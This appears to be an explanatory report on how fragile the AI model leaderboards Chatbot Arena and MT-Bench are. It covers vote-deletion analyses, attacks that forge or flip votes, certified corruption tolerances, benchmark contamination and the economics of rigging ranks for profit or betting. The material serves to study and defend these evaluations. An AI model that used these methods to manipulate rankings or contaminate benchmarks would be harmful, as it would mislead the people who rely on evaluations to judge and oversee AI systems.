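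change in gap ≈ −(result − expected result) × reach.

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is the probability of winning under the fitted scores. Reach measures how strongly a battle between those two opponents affects the gap. It equals cᵀH⁻¹x, where x marks the two models that met, c marks the two whose gap is being measured, and H describes how much information all the battles provide about each model's strength.

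Suppose the second-placed model has 4,000 battles on record, mostly against models with about the same score. Removing one loss to such a model raises its score by about 0.09 Arena points. Removing a loss to a model it should beat 90% of the time raises its score by about 0.16 points, because the scores made that loss less likely.

The method scores every vote this way, sorts the votes by score and removes them from the top until the estimated gap changes sign. It then refits the ranking without those votes to check that the order really changes. An earlier version of the paper reports that this took under three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

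The refit makes a positive result certain, so the method can show that a ranking is fragile. It can't show that a ranking is robust, because several votes can mask one another, so that none looks important alone even though removing them together would move the ranking a lot.

### Two votes out of 57,477

The top two models were GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview, two versions of the same model. The two votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, small open models that ranked 22nd and 45th. Without them, GPT-4-0125-preview takes first place. (The paper is inconsistent about which version led, but removing a model's losses can only help it.)

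Leaving out ties also changes which model comes first. In an earlier version of the paper, which excluded them, GPT-4-0125-preview led before any votes were deleted, and deleting nine votes moved it to second.

Both votes look like mistakes. One user asked how to make installable Python classes, and the other asked for C++ project ideas for a CV. When the researchers showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, it clearly preferred GPT-4's answer each time. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that the voters may have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better. But the method selects surprising results, so it will tend to find dubious votes in any dataset, and these two are poor evidence of how often Arena's visitors make mistakes.

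Some lower cutoffs were just as easy to change. It took 29 deletions to change which models were in the top three, but three were enough for the top five, and one was enough for either the top ten or the top twenty. Every deleted vote involved at least one of the two models that swapped places. Min and colleagues, however, could raise a model's rank by adding forged votes only to battles between other models.

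### Other arenas, judge models and sports

Huang, Shen and colleagues ran the same check on eight other datasets, including two from sport. The table gives the size of the set they found for each dataset.

| Dataset | Source of results | Comparisons | Deletions that change the leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| NBA basketball | Games | 109,892 | 17 (0.015%) |
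| Chatbot Arena | Judge model | 49,938 | 9 (0.018%) |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) |
| WebDev Arena | Visitors | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) |
| MT-Bench | Judge model | 2,400 | 40 (1.67%) |
| ATP tennis | Matches | 278 | 6 (2.16%) |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) |

The Arena ranking was more fragile with human votes than with a judge model, but the reverse was true for MT-Bench, so neither kind of judging was consistently more robust.

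The researchers suggest that MT-Bench holds up better because its 58 annotators were mostly graduate students and its questions were carefully written to test reasoning and maths. The questions may well help, but the annotators are probably not the main reason. When a judge model replaced them, MT-Bench still needed about 90 times the share of deletions that the judge-model version of Arena did.

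The size of the lead probably matters more. In the earlier analysis without ties, the MT-Bench leader won 63% of its battles against the runner-up, compared with 55% on Arena. The basketball result also supports this, since NBA games have no careless voters, yet the ranking is still fragile. The researchers suspect the best teams are very close in skill.

The percentages also exaggerate the difference between the two benchmarks. Arena's votes are spread over 64 models, so only a small share directly affect which model ranks first. On MT-Bench, one model appeared in 30.3% of the comparisons.

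### Deleting, flipping and adding votes

Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to flipped and added votes on seven of these datasets. In the results shown here for added votes, the search chooses which two models are compared and which one wins. "None found" means that the search found no set of votes, up to 5% of the dataset's size, that changed the leader.

| Dataset | Deletions | Flips | Additions |
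| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena, visitors | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, judge model | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| NBA basketball | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| Vision Arena | 50 | 25 | None found |
| WebDev Arena | 179 | 12 | None found |
| ATP tennis | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| MT-Bench, experts | 92 | 46 | None found |

On the Arena data, this search needed five deletions to change the leader, while Huang, Shen and colleagues needed two. The leader did change when they refitted the ranking without those two votes, so the true minimum is at most two. This search can miss a smaller set because it is greedy: it scores every vote once and removes the highest-scoring ones, without rescoring the rest after each removal or looking for votes that work better in combination. Huang, Shen and colleagues also scored votes only once, so the difference between the two results presumably comes from details of the calculation.

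If removing two losses puts a model first, turning those losses into wins must also put it first, so the minimum number of flips cannot be three.

The gap between the two searches is much larger on WebDev Arena, where the results are 179 deletions and 18. The earlier comparison of 179 deletions with 12 flips therefore greatly overstates the advantage of flipping, since 12 flips is only modestly fewer than 18 deletions.

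The numbers of additions also look too high. A forged win for the runner-up over the leader has at least about half the effect of the best possible flip, because the leader had at least an even chance of winning that battle, based on the scores. An attacker should therefore need no more than about two additions per flip, or roughly 50 on Vision Arena, 24 on WebDev Arena and 92 on MT-Bench, all well within the 5% limit. The search seems to have added each possible match-up at most once, while a real attacker could forge the same result repeatedly. A result of "none found" is therefore not evidence that a leaderboard is safe from forged votes.

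### Is a near-tie a finding?

One objection is that the top two models on Arena were tied, so any small change could reorder them. The study's data support this. When Huang, Shen and colleagues deleted 1% of the Arena votes at random, the leader changed in 23 of 100 trials. When they deleted 0.1%, it changed in 3% of trials. Both rates imply a lead of about 0.07 standard errors, so which model ranked first was close to chance. On the other eight datasets, deleting 1% at random never changed the leader.

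The researchers reply that a confidence interval covers only sampling error, while a deletion test checks whether the result depends on a few votes in the existing sample. ICML's *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, the abstract of a 2026 keynote on the work, explains that this matters because readers want to know which model will do best on their own tasks. Those tasks are never a perfect random sample of what people asked on Arena, so a conclusion that depends on a handful of votes may not hold for them.

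That is a good reason to run both tests, but they give the same result for a lead of 0.07 standard errors. Cases where the models are further apart are more interesting. When the researchers removed one of the two GPT-4 versions from the data, changing the leader took 38 deletions. When they removed all the models in second to fifth place, it took 63. They still describe this as very fragile, since 63 is 0.1% of the dataset. It is also about 3.5% of an average model's battles in that dataset, which sounds much less alarming.

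They also tested Arena's ranking by confidence intervals, in which models with overlapping intervals can share a rank. Changing the group in first place took 29 deletions on Chatbot Arena, 125 on Vision Arena and 160 on WebDev Arena. But the group also counts as changed when another model joins it, a smaller change than the leader losing first place. On Search Arena, changing the group took 25 deletions, fewer than the 61 needed to replace the leader.

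Oyarhoseini and colleagues also counted the changes needed to separate two models' intervals in the new order. On the Arena data, swapping two models across the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place took two deletions, one flip or two additions. Separating their intervals took 19 deletions, 12 flips or 26 additions. Across datasets, separation took an average of 13 times as many changes as a swap, with a range from about 5 to 114 times.

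These results are the best answer to the objection because they show that a few dozen changes can create a lead that looks statistically solid. They do not show how many changes this would take at the top, because the researchers chose the boundary in each ranking where the intervals were easiest to separate. Multiplying the two deletions for first place by 13 would therefore not give a reliable estimate.

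### Why more votes do not solve the problem

According to ICML, this kind of fragility depends on a signal-to-noise ratio and does not disappear with more data. As in the two-model example at the start, erasing a given lead takes the same share of the votes no matter how many votes there are.

In their conference slides for *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it. By that rule, any lead below about 3.5 Arena points would be questionable for two models that meet only each other.

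The rule is much too strict for a leaderboard with hundreds of models. On Arena's Text leaderboard in November 2026, the average model had taken part in about 43,000 battles. If the leader had fought that many, all against opponents of its own strength, an analyst could erase its 7-point lead by deleting about 870 of its wins. That is 2% of its own battles but only 0.009% of all votes. Under the rule, almost any lead would count as questionable, so the share of a model's own battles is a more useful measure.

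### Why attackers need hundreds

Dataset size explains much of the difference between a handful of votes and several hundred. Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated their attack on 1,670,250 votes, 29 times as many as in the smaller Arena dataset. If the number of added votes needed to shift a ranking grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, nine in the smaller dataset would correspond to about 260 in the larger one.

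Near-ties in the larger record also involve more votes. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) examines three closely matched pairs of models from the same period, in which the weaker model scored between 48.8% and 49.5% over more than 6,000 direct battles. The stronger model led by roughly 60 to 155 votes.

The rest of the difference comes from hindsight. An analyst can search the finished record for the most damaging upsets, while an attacker on a live site cannot delete votes and has to work with the battles that come up. In Fleisig and colleagues' simulation, for example, the attacker receives a stream of new comparisons and can only decide how to vote on each. This is a serious handicap when promoting a strong model, because forged wins over weaker opponents add little to its score.

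The right number to quote therefore depends on the question:

- For the effect of a few mistaken votes on the published order, quote the deletions. On this Arena dataset that is two.
- For somebody who can alter the site's records, quote the flips, which here means at most two.
- For an outsider voting on a live arena, quote a simulated attack, such as the one that took 696 forged votes.
- For a claim that one model is clearly ahead, quote the number of changes that would separate the intervals the other way.

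Ordinary data cleaning can also delete votes. *Certified Corruption Budgets* reports that Arena's official analysis of its 2024 record discarded some votes on very common prompts to reduce their weight. This cut the record by about 7%, from 1,799,991 votes to 1,670,250. When two models are nearly tied, such cleaning can unintentionally decide which one ranks first.

### What an operator can do about it

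Huang, Shen and colleagues have released the code for their check and advise operators to run it before publishing a ranking. They also suggest sending specialised prompts to people who know the subject, using mediators to assess votes in more detail, and comparing models within categories of prompts. They did not test any of these measures.

They also suggest asking voters how confident they are and giving uncertain votes less weight. That could reduce the effect of careless votes, but it might make manipulation easier. An attacker would always claim to be certain, so each forged vote would count for more than an honest but uncertain one.

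An operator could also inspect the most influential votes, but should be careful about deleting them. These votes are often upsets, and a site that routinely discarded upsets would make strong models look stronger than they are. Oyarhoseini and colleagues recommend responding to a fragile result by reporting the ranking more cautiously, collecting more data or delaying an update, instead of treating the votes as invalid.

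The most useful extra data for comparing two versions of the same model may be battles between them. In simulations based on Arena's 2024 votes, Bakshi and colleagues estimated how often a new version would beat the old one. With 1,000 direct votes, the typical error was 1.5 percentage points. With 1,000 votes against unrelated opponents and an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, it was 3.0 points, and tripling the number of votes only reduced it to 2.7. The simulation assumes that their fitted model is correct, but the idea would be easy to try on a live site. However, showing the two leaders more often would also give an attacker more chances to vote on them.

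## Can a ranking come with a guarantee of how much corruption it withstands?

A leaderboard can state how many forged votes each of its claims withstands, so that "A leads B" becomes "A leads B, unless an attacker forged more than 494 of these 10,000 votes". *Certified Corruption Budgets*, an October 2026 paper by Hamed Khosravi and Xiaoming Huo of the Georgia Institute of Technology, shows how to calculate this number, the claim's corruption tolerance, and proves a guarantee for it. The tolerance gives a lower bound on the number of forged votes needed to shift a ranking, whereas simulated attacks give only upper bounds.

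A record is one battle, or one test question on which a site compares two models. The site picks an error rate, 5% in all the paper's experiments, and recalculates the tolerance after every record. At that rate, there is at least a 95% chance that every statement the site ever publishes about the pair is true, so either model A really leads or the attacker corrupted more records than the stated tolerance. This holds even if the attacker watches every update before acting, and however many records the attacker corrupts. If the evidence is too weak, the site makes no claim.

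### Why ordinary intervals and fixed limits fail

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is wrong 5% of the time when calculated once, after a number of votes chosen in advance. Arena publishes intervals of this kind, but people read its leaderboard all the time, and each look is another chance to see a wrong interval. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) measured this effect on simulated leaderboards of six equally good models. Over 200 looks, rank intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs.

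Scientists make the same mistake when they check their results and then decide whether to collect more data. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite a survey in which 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to doing this. They also review the remedy, a family of "anytime-valid" methods whose error rate covers all the checks together. These methods assume that every record is genuine.

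Other methods allow for corruption at a rate fixed in advance, such as the tests in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) and the intervals in *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences* (Wang and Ramdas, 2023). A site that allows for 1% corruption at each step is protected against an attacker who inserts a forged vote at random about once in a hundred records, but not against one who waits for a close contest and then casts 40 forged votes in a row.

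Raising the allowance doesn't help. If two models are equal, a genuine vote has a 50% chance of going to A, but a vote forged for A is certain to. To allow for even one such vote, the site must assume that any vote's chance of going to A could be 50 percentage points away from fair. Every possible sequence of votes, including 10,000 straight wins for A, is then consistent with two equal models, so no amount of data can support a claim that one is better.

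*Certified Corruption Budgets* simulates such a burst, using 5,000 genuine battles between equal models. After 20 forged wins, an ordinary anytime-valid test falsely declared a leader in 33% of runs. A simplified version of the fixed-rate tests did so in 27%, even though its allowance was set from the attacker's true budget. After 40 forged wins, both tests were wrong in every run. The new method's error rate stayed below 5%.

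### Betting on the leader

The method measures evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on A in every battle. Ramdas and colleagues call this approach "testing by betting". It works as follows:

1. The gambler chooses a bet b, a number between 0 and 2. If A wins, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + b/2. If B wins, the multiplier is 1 − b/2, and a tie changes nothing. With a bet of 0.2, the gambler gains or loses 10% of the current wealth.
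2. If A is no better than B, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler can't expect to make money. A theorem from 1939, Ville's inequality, puts the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 units at no more than 1 in 20. Wealth of 20 is therefore evidence for A at the 5% level, whenever somebody looks.
3. The cap on the bet limits what one bad record can do. A forged win multiplies the wealth by 1 + b/2 and no more.
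4. The site takes the logarithm of the wealth, subtracts the amount needed to reach 20, and divides the remainder by the most that one bad record can fake.

As a formula,

tolerance = ⌊ln(αK) / c⌋.

K is the gambler's wealth, α is the error rate, and the brackets round down. The cost c is ln(1 + b/2) for a forged record and ln((2 + b)/(2 − b)) for an altered one.

With a constant bet, a burst of forged votes has no advantage over the same votes spread out. The multipliers give the same product in any order, so 40 forged wins in a row raise the final wealth exactly as much as 40 spread over a year.

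### A worked example

Suppose A wins 5,500 of 10,000 battles against B, with no ties. With a bet of 0.2, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth is

5,500 × ln 1.1 + 4,500 × ln 0.9 = 50.1.

Reaching 20 units takes ln 20, or 3.0, which leaves a margin of 47.1. Each forged win can account for at most 0.0953 of that margin, so the claim withstands 494 forged records. Each altered record can account for up to 0.2007, so the claim withstands 234 altered records.

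| Bet | Logarithm of final wealth | Forged records withstood | Altered records withstood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −67.3 | no claim | no claim |
| 0.2 | 50.1 | 494 | 234 |
| 0.1 | 37.5 | 707 | 345 |
| 0.05 | 21.9 | 764 | 377 |
| 0.02 | 9.5 | 653 | 325 |

A gambler who bets 0.5 loses nearly everything, because a 55% win rate is too low for such large stakes. A bet of 0.05 earns much less than a bet of 0.2 but gives a higher tolerance, because each forged win adds much less to the gambler's wealth. At 0.02, the wealth has grown so slowly that the threshold of 3.0 is almost a third of its logarithm.

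A leads by 1,000 votes here, so no bet could certify more than 999 forged or 499 altered records. The paper also proves that no other valid method can do substantially better in the long run. If A and its rival are equally good and an attacker forges a tenth of the records in A's favor, A wins that tenth and half of the rest, or 55% in total. Nobody could tell this result from a genuine 55%. Changing a twentieth of the records from losses to wins produces the same result. At a 55% win rate, a valid tolerance therefore cannot be much above 10% of the records for forgeries or 5% for alterations.

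The site must choose its bet before it sees the data, and the best bet depends on how far apart the models are. The researchers therefore run fourteen gamblers at once, with bets from 1 down to 0.011. They reduce each gambler's wealth by the most that a given number of bad records could have added, then average the results. In this example, the combined method certifies the ranking against about 700 forged records, fewer than the 764 for the best bet in the table, but the site doesn't have to guess the best bet in advance.

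The guarantee is much weaker for narrow leads. If A had won 52% of the battles, a bet of 0.05 would certify the ranking against 157 forged records, although it would take 400 to erase A's lead in the count. The difference of 243 comes mostly from allowing for luck.

Narrow leads also take more battles to certify. In simulations with a true win rate of 55%, the combined method needed an average of 807 battles before it could make any claim and 6,327 before the claim withstood 400 forged records. With a true win rate of 52%, those averages rose to 4,866 and 20,936.

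### What the attacker can see

The cost of a bad record depends on what the attacker knows when it acts. The paper has three classes:

- A predictable attacker decides what to do before seeing the genuine outcome. Anyone who casts extra votes from fake accounts belongs here, since a forged vote replaces no genuine one.
- A value-dependent attacker sees a genuine vote and then decides whether to change it, as a corrupt annotator could.
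- An offline attacker sees every genuine outcome, including future ones, before choosing which to change. The example in the paper is a developer who knows every question in a benchmark in advance and can train on the ones it chooses.

Altering a record has about twice the effect of adding a forged one, just as flipping one vote shortened a lead by as much as two forged votes did. With a bet of 0.2, a forged win multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.1. Turning a loss into a win changes the multiplier from 0.9 to 1.1, which raises the wealth by a factor of 1.22, slightly more than the 1.21 from two forged wins.

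The attacker gets this full benefit only if it can identify the losses, because many of the votes it overwrites without looking will already have been wins. In a simulation where the attacker flipped the first 20 losses, the tolerance for forged records gave a false statement in 94% of runs, while the tolerance for altered records stayed valid. Knowing future votes gives the attacker no further advantage if the gamblers' bets are constant.

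An operator can therefore publish the larger number only if it is sure nobody can change votes in its database. A benchmark operator should publish the smaller number, because a developer may have trained on chosen questions.

### If the better model changes

The formula above certifies that A had an edge over B at some point, not that A leads now. The two claims are equivalent if A's chance of winning stays the same. The researchers give a second version for the usual claim, that A leads on average so far, with a slightly different rule for the gambler's wealth. In the worked example, it gives the same tolerances for forged records, 494 with a bet of 0.2 and 764 with a bet of 0.05. Ties lower the tolerance a little.

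The researchers simulated a model that won 60% of its first 1,000 battles and 40% of the rest. Its overall lead lasted until battle 2,000, but both versions typically withdrew the claim about 420 battles after the change.

### Tolerances on real Arena votes

The researchers applied the method to 1.8 million public Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They followed four pairs of models over time. By the end, the rankings of clearly separated pairs could withstand about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, while the ranking of the closest pair could withstand about 200. The table shows five of the twenty most frequently compared pairs, each analyzed separately.

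| Claim | Direct battles | Lead in votes | Forged votes withstood | Altered votes withstood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B over Llama 3 8B | 14,858 | 2,287 | 2,056 | 1,009 |
| Claude 3 Opus over Llama 3 70B | 11,971 | 1,304 | 1,053 | 517 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet over Claude 3 Haiku | 6,751 | 400 | 214 | 104 |
| Claude 3 Opus over GPT-4 (0125 preview) | 7,190 | 222 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo over Claude 3 Opus | 6,470 | 69 | no claim | no claim |

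In the first four rows, the tolerance for forged votes is 186 to 251 votes lower than the lead. Subtracting this allowance for luck still leaves a substantial tolerance when the lead is wide, but almost none when the lead is 222 votes.

The guarantee only slightly reduces the number of forged votes that can be tolerated. For pairs that withstand more than 500 forged votes, that number is 90% to 97% of what an ordinary confidence interval, calculated once at the end, would tolerate.

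A leaderboard contains many claims about which model is better, and at a 5% error rate for each pair, some would be false by chance. To keep the chance of even one false claim at 5%, the researchers required stronger evidence for each of the 16,512 ordered pairs of models. Using the last 120 days of votes, they could certify 613 pairs. GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on 5,868 battles, withstood 53 forged votes when tested alone, but they could not certify it under the stricter standard. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 Turbo withstood 345 forged votes when tested alone and 225 under the stricter standard.

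An attacker can also forge losses for the leader when the claim that it leads is true. This can force the site to withdraw the certificate, though it can't make the certificate false. For the claim that Llama 3 70B ranks above Llama 3 8B, withdrawal took 1,986 forged losses, close to the tolerance of 2,056. In the three pairs tested this way, the tolerance was a good guide to how many forged results it takes to get a true claim withdrawn, as well as to get a false one certified.

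### Replaying an attack

To compare methods under attack, the researchers used the three closely matched Arena pairs from the previous section. In each replay, they drew a new set of votes at random from a pair's record and rigged some to favor the slightly weaker model. The table shows how often each method certified the false order, averaged over the three pairs with 1,000 replays per pair. Forged votes came in one burst, and flipped votes turned the weaker model's losses into wins.

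| Method | No attack | 100 forged | 400 forged | 100 flipped | 400 flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary 95% interval, updated every 50 votes | 7% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Betting with no allowance for corruption | 0% | 22% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed corruption rate | 1% | 13% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Tolerance for forged records | 0% | 1% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Tolerance for altered records | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

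Forging 400 votes, about 6% of a pair's record, made an ordinary interval certify the wrong model nearly every time. The fourth row also shows that the guarantee depends on choosing the right attacker class, since the tolerance for forged records gives no protection against 100 flipped votes.

These are simulations on past votes. The researchers had no records of real attacks to test, because none are public.

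### Tolerances on benchmarks

On a benchmark, a record counts as a win for model A over model B if A answers the question correctly and B does not. If both are right or both are wrong, it is a tie. The researchers tested four small open models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Qwen2.5-7B beat Llama 3.1 8B by 3,571 questions to 1,156, and that ranking withstands 1,102 altered items. Its lead over Gemma 2 9B, 1,550 to 1,410, is too small to certify.

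The altered-item figures are conservative estimates of how much contamination a ranking withstands. When a developer trains its model on a question, only that model's answer changes. This can turn a loss into a tie or a tie into a win, which is half the change the method allows for.

Harder benchmarks gave much weaker results. The researchers compared 15 leading models from 2025 on MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval (a test of following instructions) and Omni-MATH (olympiad maths problems), and 11 models from 2025 and 2026 on SWE-bench Verified. When they made claims about every pair of models at once, they could not certify the order of the top two on any of the five benchmarks. The strongest claim within any top five was that o3 ranks above GPT-5 on Omni-MATH, which withstands 7 altered items out of 1,000.

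On SWE-bench Verified, the six best models scored between 72.8% and 76.8%, a spread of 20 tasks out of 500. None of the six could be certified above another, even when that was the only claim being tested. This is mainly because these benchmarks, which have between 446 and 1,000 items, are too small to separate models with such close scores. Their order is uncertain even if nobody cheats, so there is no tolerance for corruption to certify.

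The researchers also simulated flipped items on these benchmarks. When they flipped the first five questions that the weaker model lost, an ordinary interval certified the wrong order in 35% to 73% of replays, depending on the benchmark. With ten flips, the range was 87% to 99%. This probably happens because the interval is updated every 50 items, and ten flips among the first 50 make a large difference. With the tolerance for altered records, the interval was wrong in at most 1.5% of replays for any pair.

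### A surcharge for private variants

The method can also correct for the luck a developer gains by testing private variants. For the best of V variants, the gambler must reach 20 × V units instead of 20. This takes an extra ln V of evidence, which lowers the tolerance by ln V / c records.

Singh and colleagues attributed 27 variants to Meta. With that many variants and a bet of 0.2, the claim in the worked example would withstand 459 forged records instead of 494, a reduction of 35. The reduction depends on the bet, and with a bet of 0.05 it is about 133 records, from 764 to 631.

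The surcharge grows slowly with the number of variants. At a bet of 0.2, going from 27 variants to 270 would add only 24 records. But the surcharge can't be much smaller. The paper proves that with 27 variants and the same bet, a surcharge of 26 records would be too low to keep the error rate at 5% in every case.

In a simulation with 27 variants that were no better than their opponent, publishing the luckiest one produced a false claim 52% of the time without the surcharge and 2.5% with it. The developer may create new variants in response to earlier results, which Yang and Chen's guarantee does not allow, but the site must fix the maximum number in advance. Arena gives each unreleased model its own label, so it could set and enforce such a maximum. The surcharge removes only the benefit of luck, so if one variant really is better, the developer keeps that gain.

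### Obstacles on a live leaderboard

A certificate for A over B uses only the battles between A and B. Forged votes in other battles can't affect the certificate, but they can still change the published ranks. Genuine results against other opponents don't strengthen it either, although they make up most of Arena's evidence. The paper lists this as a limitation.

The number of direct battles needed for a certificate would be a serious obstacle on today's leaderboard. By November 2026, the average pair of models on Arena's Text leaderboard had met only about 100 times. By the paper's lower bound, any valid method needs an average of about 15,000 direct battles to certify a 7-point lead, the gap between first and second place, even if no records are corrupted. That is about a third of the battles an average model has fought against all opponents. Leading models may meet each other more often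 than average, but a site that wanted to certify leads at the top would probably have to arrange many more battles between them.

Outsiders can't calculate tolerances for the current leaderboard because Arena publishes only a fraction of its data. The votes in the study end in August 2024, and newer models have long since replaced the ones it compares. LMArena (2025) later released 140,000 battles from April to July 2025, less than a tenth as many as in the study. Arena could run the method on its full data with little computation and storage, since the method only needs to store fourteen numbers per ordered pair and update them after each vote.

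The tolerance is also measured in records, not in money or attackers. One person with many accounts can cast 2,000 votes, so the researchers advise reading the tolerance alongside the price of an account. The attacker must also wait for the right pair of models to appear. If a site drew evenly from 129 models, a given pair would come up on average once in 8,256 battles, though Arena has drawn some pairs far more often.

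The guarantee does not cover two kinds of manipulation. An attacker who suppresses genuine votes, instead of adding or changing them, might still produce a false claim, and the paper leaves that problem open. A developer that tunes its model to the tastes of Arena's visitors corrupts no records, so even a very high tolerance for corruption is no evidence that the model would rank first with a different audience.

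## When is a higher rank worth its price?

A high cost deters an attacker only if it exceeds what the attacker expects to gain. No one appears to have published a measurement of what a higher rank is worth to a developer, so we don't know whether even a $99,000 attack on an arena would be too expensive. We can still work out what the answer depends on, and a site can reduce the gain from manipulation as well as raise its cost.

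### A break-even calculation

Suppose an attacker pays the cost up front. If the site detects the attack in time, with probability p, the attacker gains nothing and also pays a penalty. The attack is worthwhile on average if

gain × (1 − p) > cost + penalty × p.

All the figures in this example are hypothetical. A developer would gain $1 million from first place, the forged votes cost $50,000, and exposure would cost the developer $2 million in lost sales and reputation. With a 20% chance of detection, the attack makes an average profit of $350,000. Doubling the cost of the votes still leaves $300,000. Doubling the chance of detection turns the profit into a loss of $250,000. The attack breaks even when

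p = (gain − cost) / (gain + penalty),

which is 32% here.

The penalties in Arena's April 2026 policy are mild. If a developer misses a promised release date, withdraws access within 30 days, or swaps models, Arena only removes the model until it is retested. If a few weeks off the leaderboard cost the developer $100,000 and customers didn't react, the break-even chance of detection would rise to 86%.

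Harsher penalties for forged votes would be risky, because a site can't tell from a vote who paid for it. If a site penalized every model that received forged votes, a developer could forge votes for a rival's model to get it penalized. A site can safely discard suspicious votes, but it needs other evidence of who paid for them before it penalizes a developer.

Arena allows private testing, so detection does not deter it. A developer profits from private testing whenever the gain is more than the cost of making and testing the variants. The You-Rank-We-Rank rule handles clones differently, by removing most of the gain from them.

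### What first place brings a developer

Developers care about their ranks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). An earlier article from The Next Web (2026) reports that labs also refer to the rankings before releases and product decisions.

The boldest claim about money is that Nano Banana, a Google image model, changed Google's market share overnight and moved billions of dollars in stock value. It comes from the notes to Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, a podcast interview with Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos. Visitors to Arena had tried the model under that codename before its release. The claim is the show's description, not a measurement, and a popular image model might have had the same effect without a leaderboard.

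The value of a rank is hard to measure because better models tend both to rank higher and to attract more customers. A correlation between rank and sales would therefore not show that the rank caused the sales. Stronger evidence would come from cases where a model's rank changed but the model did not, for instance after a site adopted a new aggregation rule.

### Betting on rankings

A bettor can calculate the value of a rank much more easily, because the payout is fixed. If models tie on rank in Polymarket's December 2026 bet on Arena's Text leaderboard, the one with the higher unrounded Arena score wins, according to Polymarket Explorer's *will amazon have the best ai model*. A lead of a fraction of a point could therefore be enough. The bet also uses the ranking without style control, which doesn't adjust for the advantage of long or heavily formatted answers.

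Trading volumes look large, but they are hard to interpret and do not measure how much an attacker could win. Accrue's *which company has the best ai model end of january* shows $29.0 million of trading on who would be first at the end of January 2026. It shows $7.5 million for one possible winner, the Chinese company Meituan, while Polymarket Explorer's *will meituan have the best ai model* shows $258,000 from 551 traders, or about $470 each. The two Meituan figures would match if Accrue counted each share at its $1 payout and Polymarket Explorer counted the price paid, at an average of 3.4 cents.

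Most of the betting is on first place. For February, Accrue's *which company has the best ai model end of february* shows $22.5 million bet, about 97 times the $233,000 on its *which company has the third best ai model end of february*.

People can also bet on benchmark suites. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) describes a contract on Kalshi, another prediction market, that pays out based on which company leads LiveBench's coding average at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. In August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points, and OpenAI's best model had 83.94. Traders priced an Anthropic win at nearly 60 cents on the dollar, while a panel of eight forecasters gave it a median probability of 35%.

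Two of Kalshi's rules could help a manipulator. If a company not on Kalshi's list comes first, all nine contracts become worthless. Corrections made to the leaderboard after the deadline also don't count. Abacus.AI, which is unlisted, was fifth in August with a fine-tuned version of Kimi K3, 3.5 points behind the leader. Someone who had bet against the listed companies would profit if such a model were first at the deadline, even if LiveBench removed it the next day. A newer version of Arena's policy accepts only "first-party foundation models", which would probably exclude a fine-tuned version of another company's model.

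### What each kind of attacker pays

The next table applies the break-even formula to four attackers, again with hypothetical figures. The last column shows the chance of detection above which the attack loses money on average.

| Attacker | Gain | Cost | Penalty | Break-even chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's owner | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $2,000,000 | 32% |
| A rival developer | $300,000 | $100,000 | $2,000,000 | 9% |
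| A bettor | $180,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | 40% |
| A fan | $50 | $10 | $0 | 80% |

Of the three attackers motivated by money, the owner has the lowest cost because it needs no classifier, but it also risks its reputation.

A rival that wants to push the leader down must learn to recognise another company's answers, and it shares the benefit with every other model that overtakes the leader. Demotion is therefore a poor investment unless the rival is in second place.

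The bettor in the table buys 200,000 shares at 10 cents each, so a win brings a profit of $180,000 on a $20,000 stake. A real bettor would struggle to find that many shares at that price, because large purchases push the price up. The December contract on Amazon, for example, had attracted only $812 from 23 traders. But a bettor has less to fear from late detection than a developer does, because an investigation that finishes a week after the payout could still ruin the developer's reputation, whereas the bettor would already have the money.

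A fan who votes for a favourite company's model spends time but no money. One fan barely affects the ranking, but 1,000 fans who each completed 45 battles would supply the 45,000 interactions that moved a model from second to first in Huang and colleagues' simulation. They would still have to recognise the model, but they wouldn't need to buy accounts, and a fraud filter would have trouble telling them from other visitors.

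### Arena's own interests

Arena decides which votes to count and how to treat developers that break its rules, but it also sells services to developers, including a paid service called AI Evaluations that it launched in September 2025. LMArena (2026), as the company was then called, named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. Its annualised revenue was $30 million in December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

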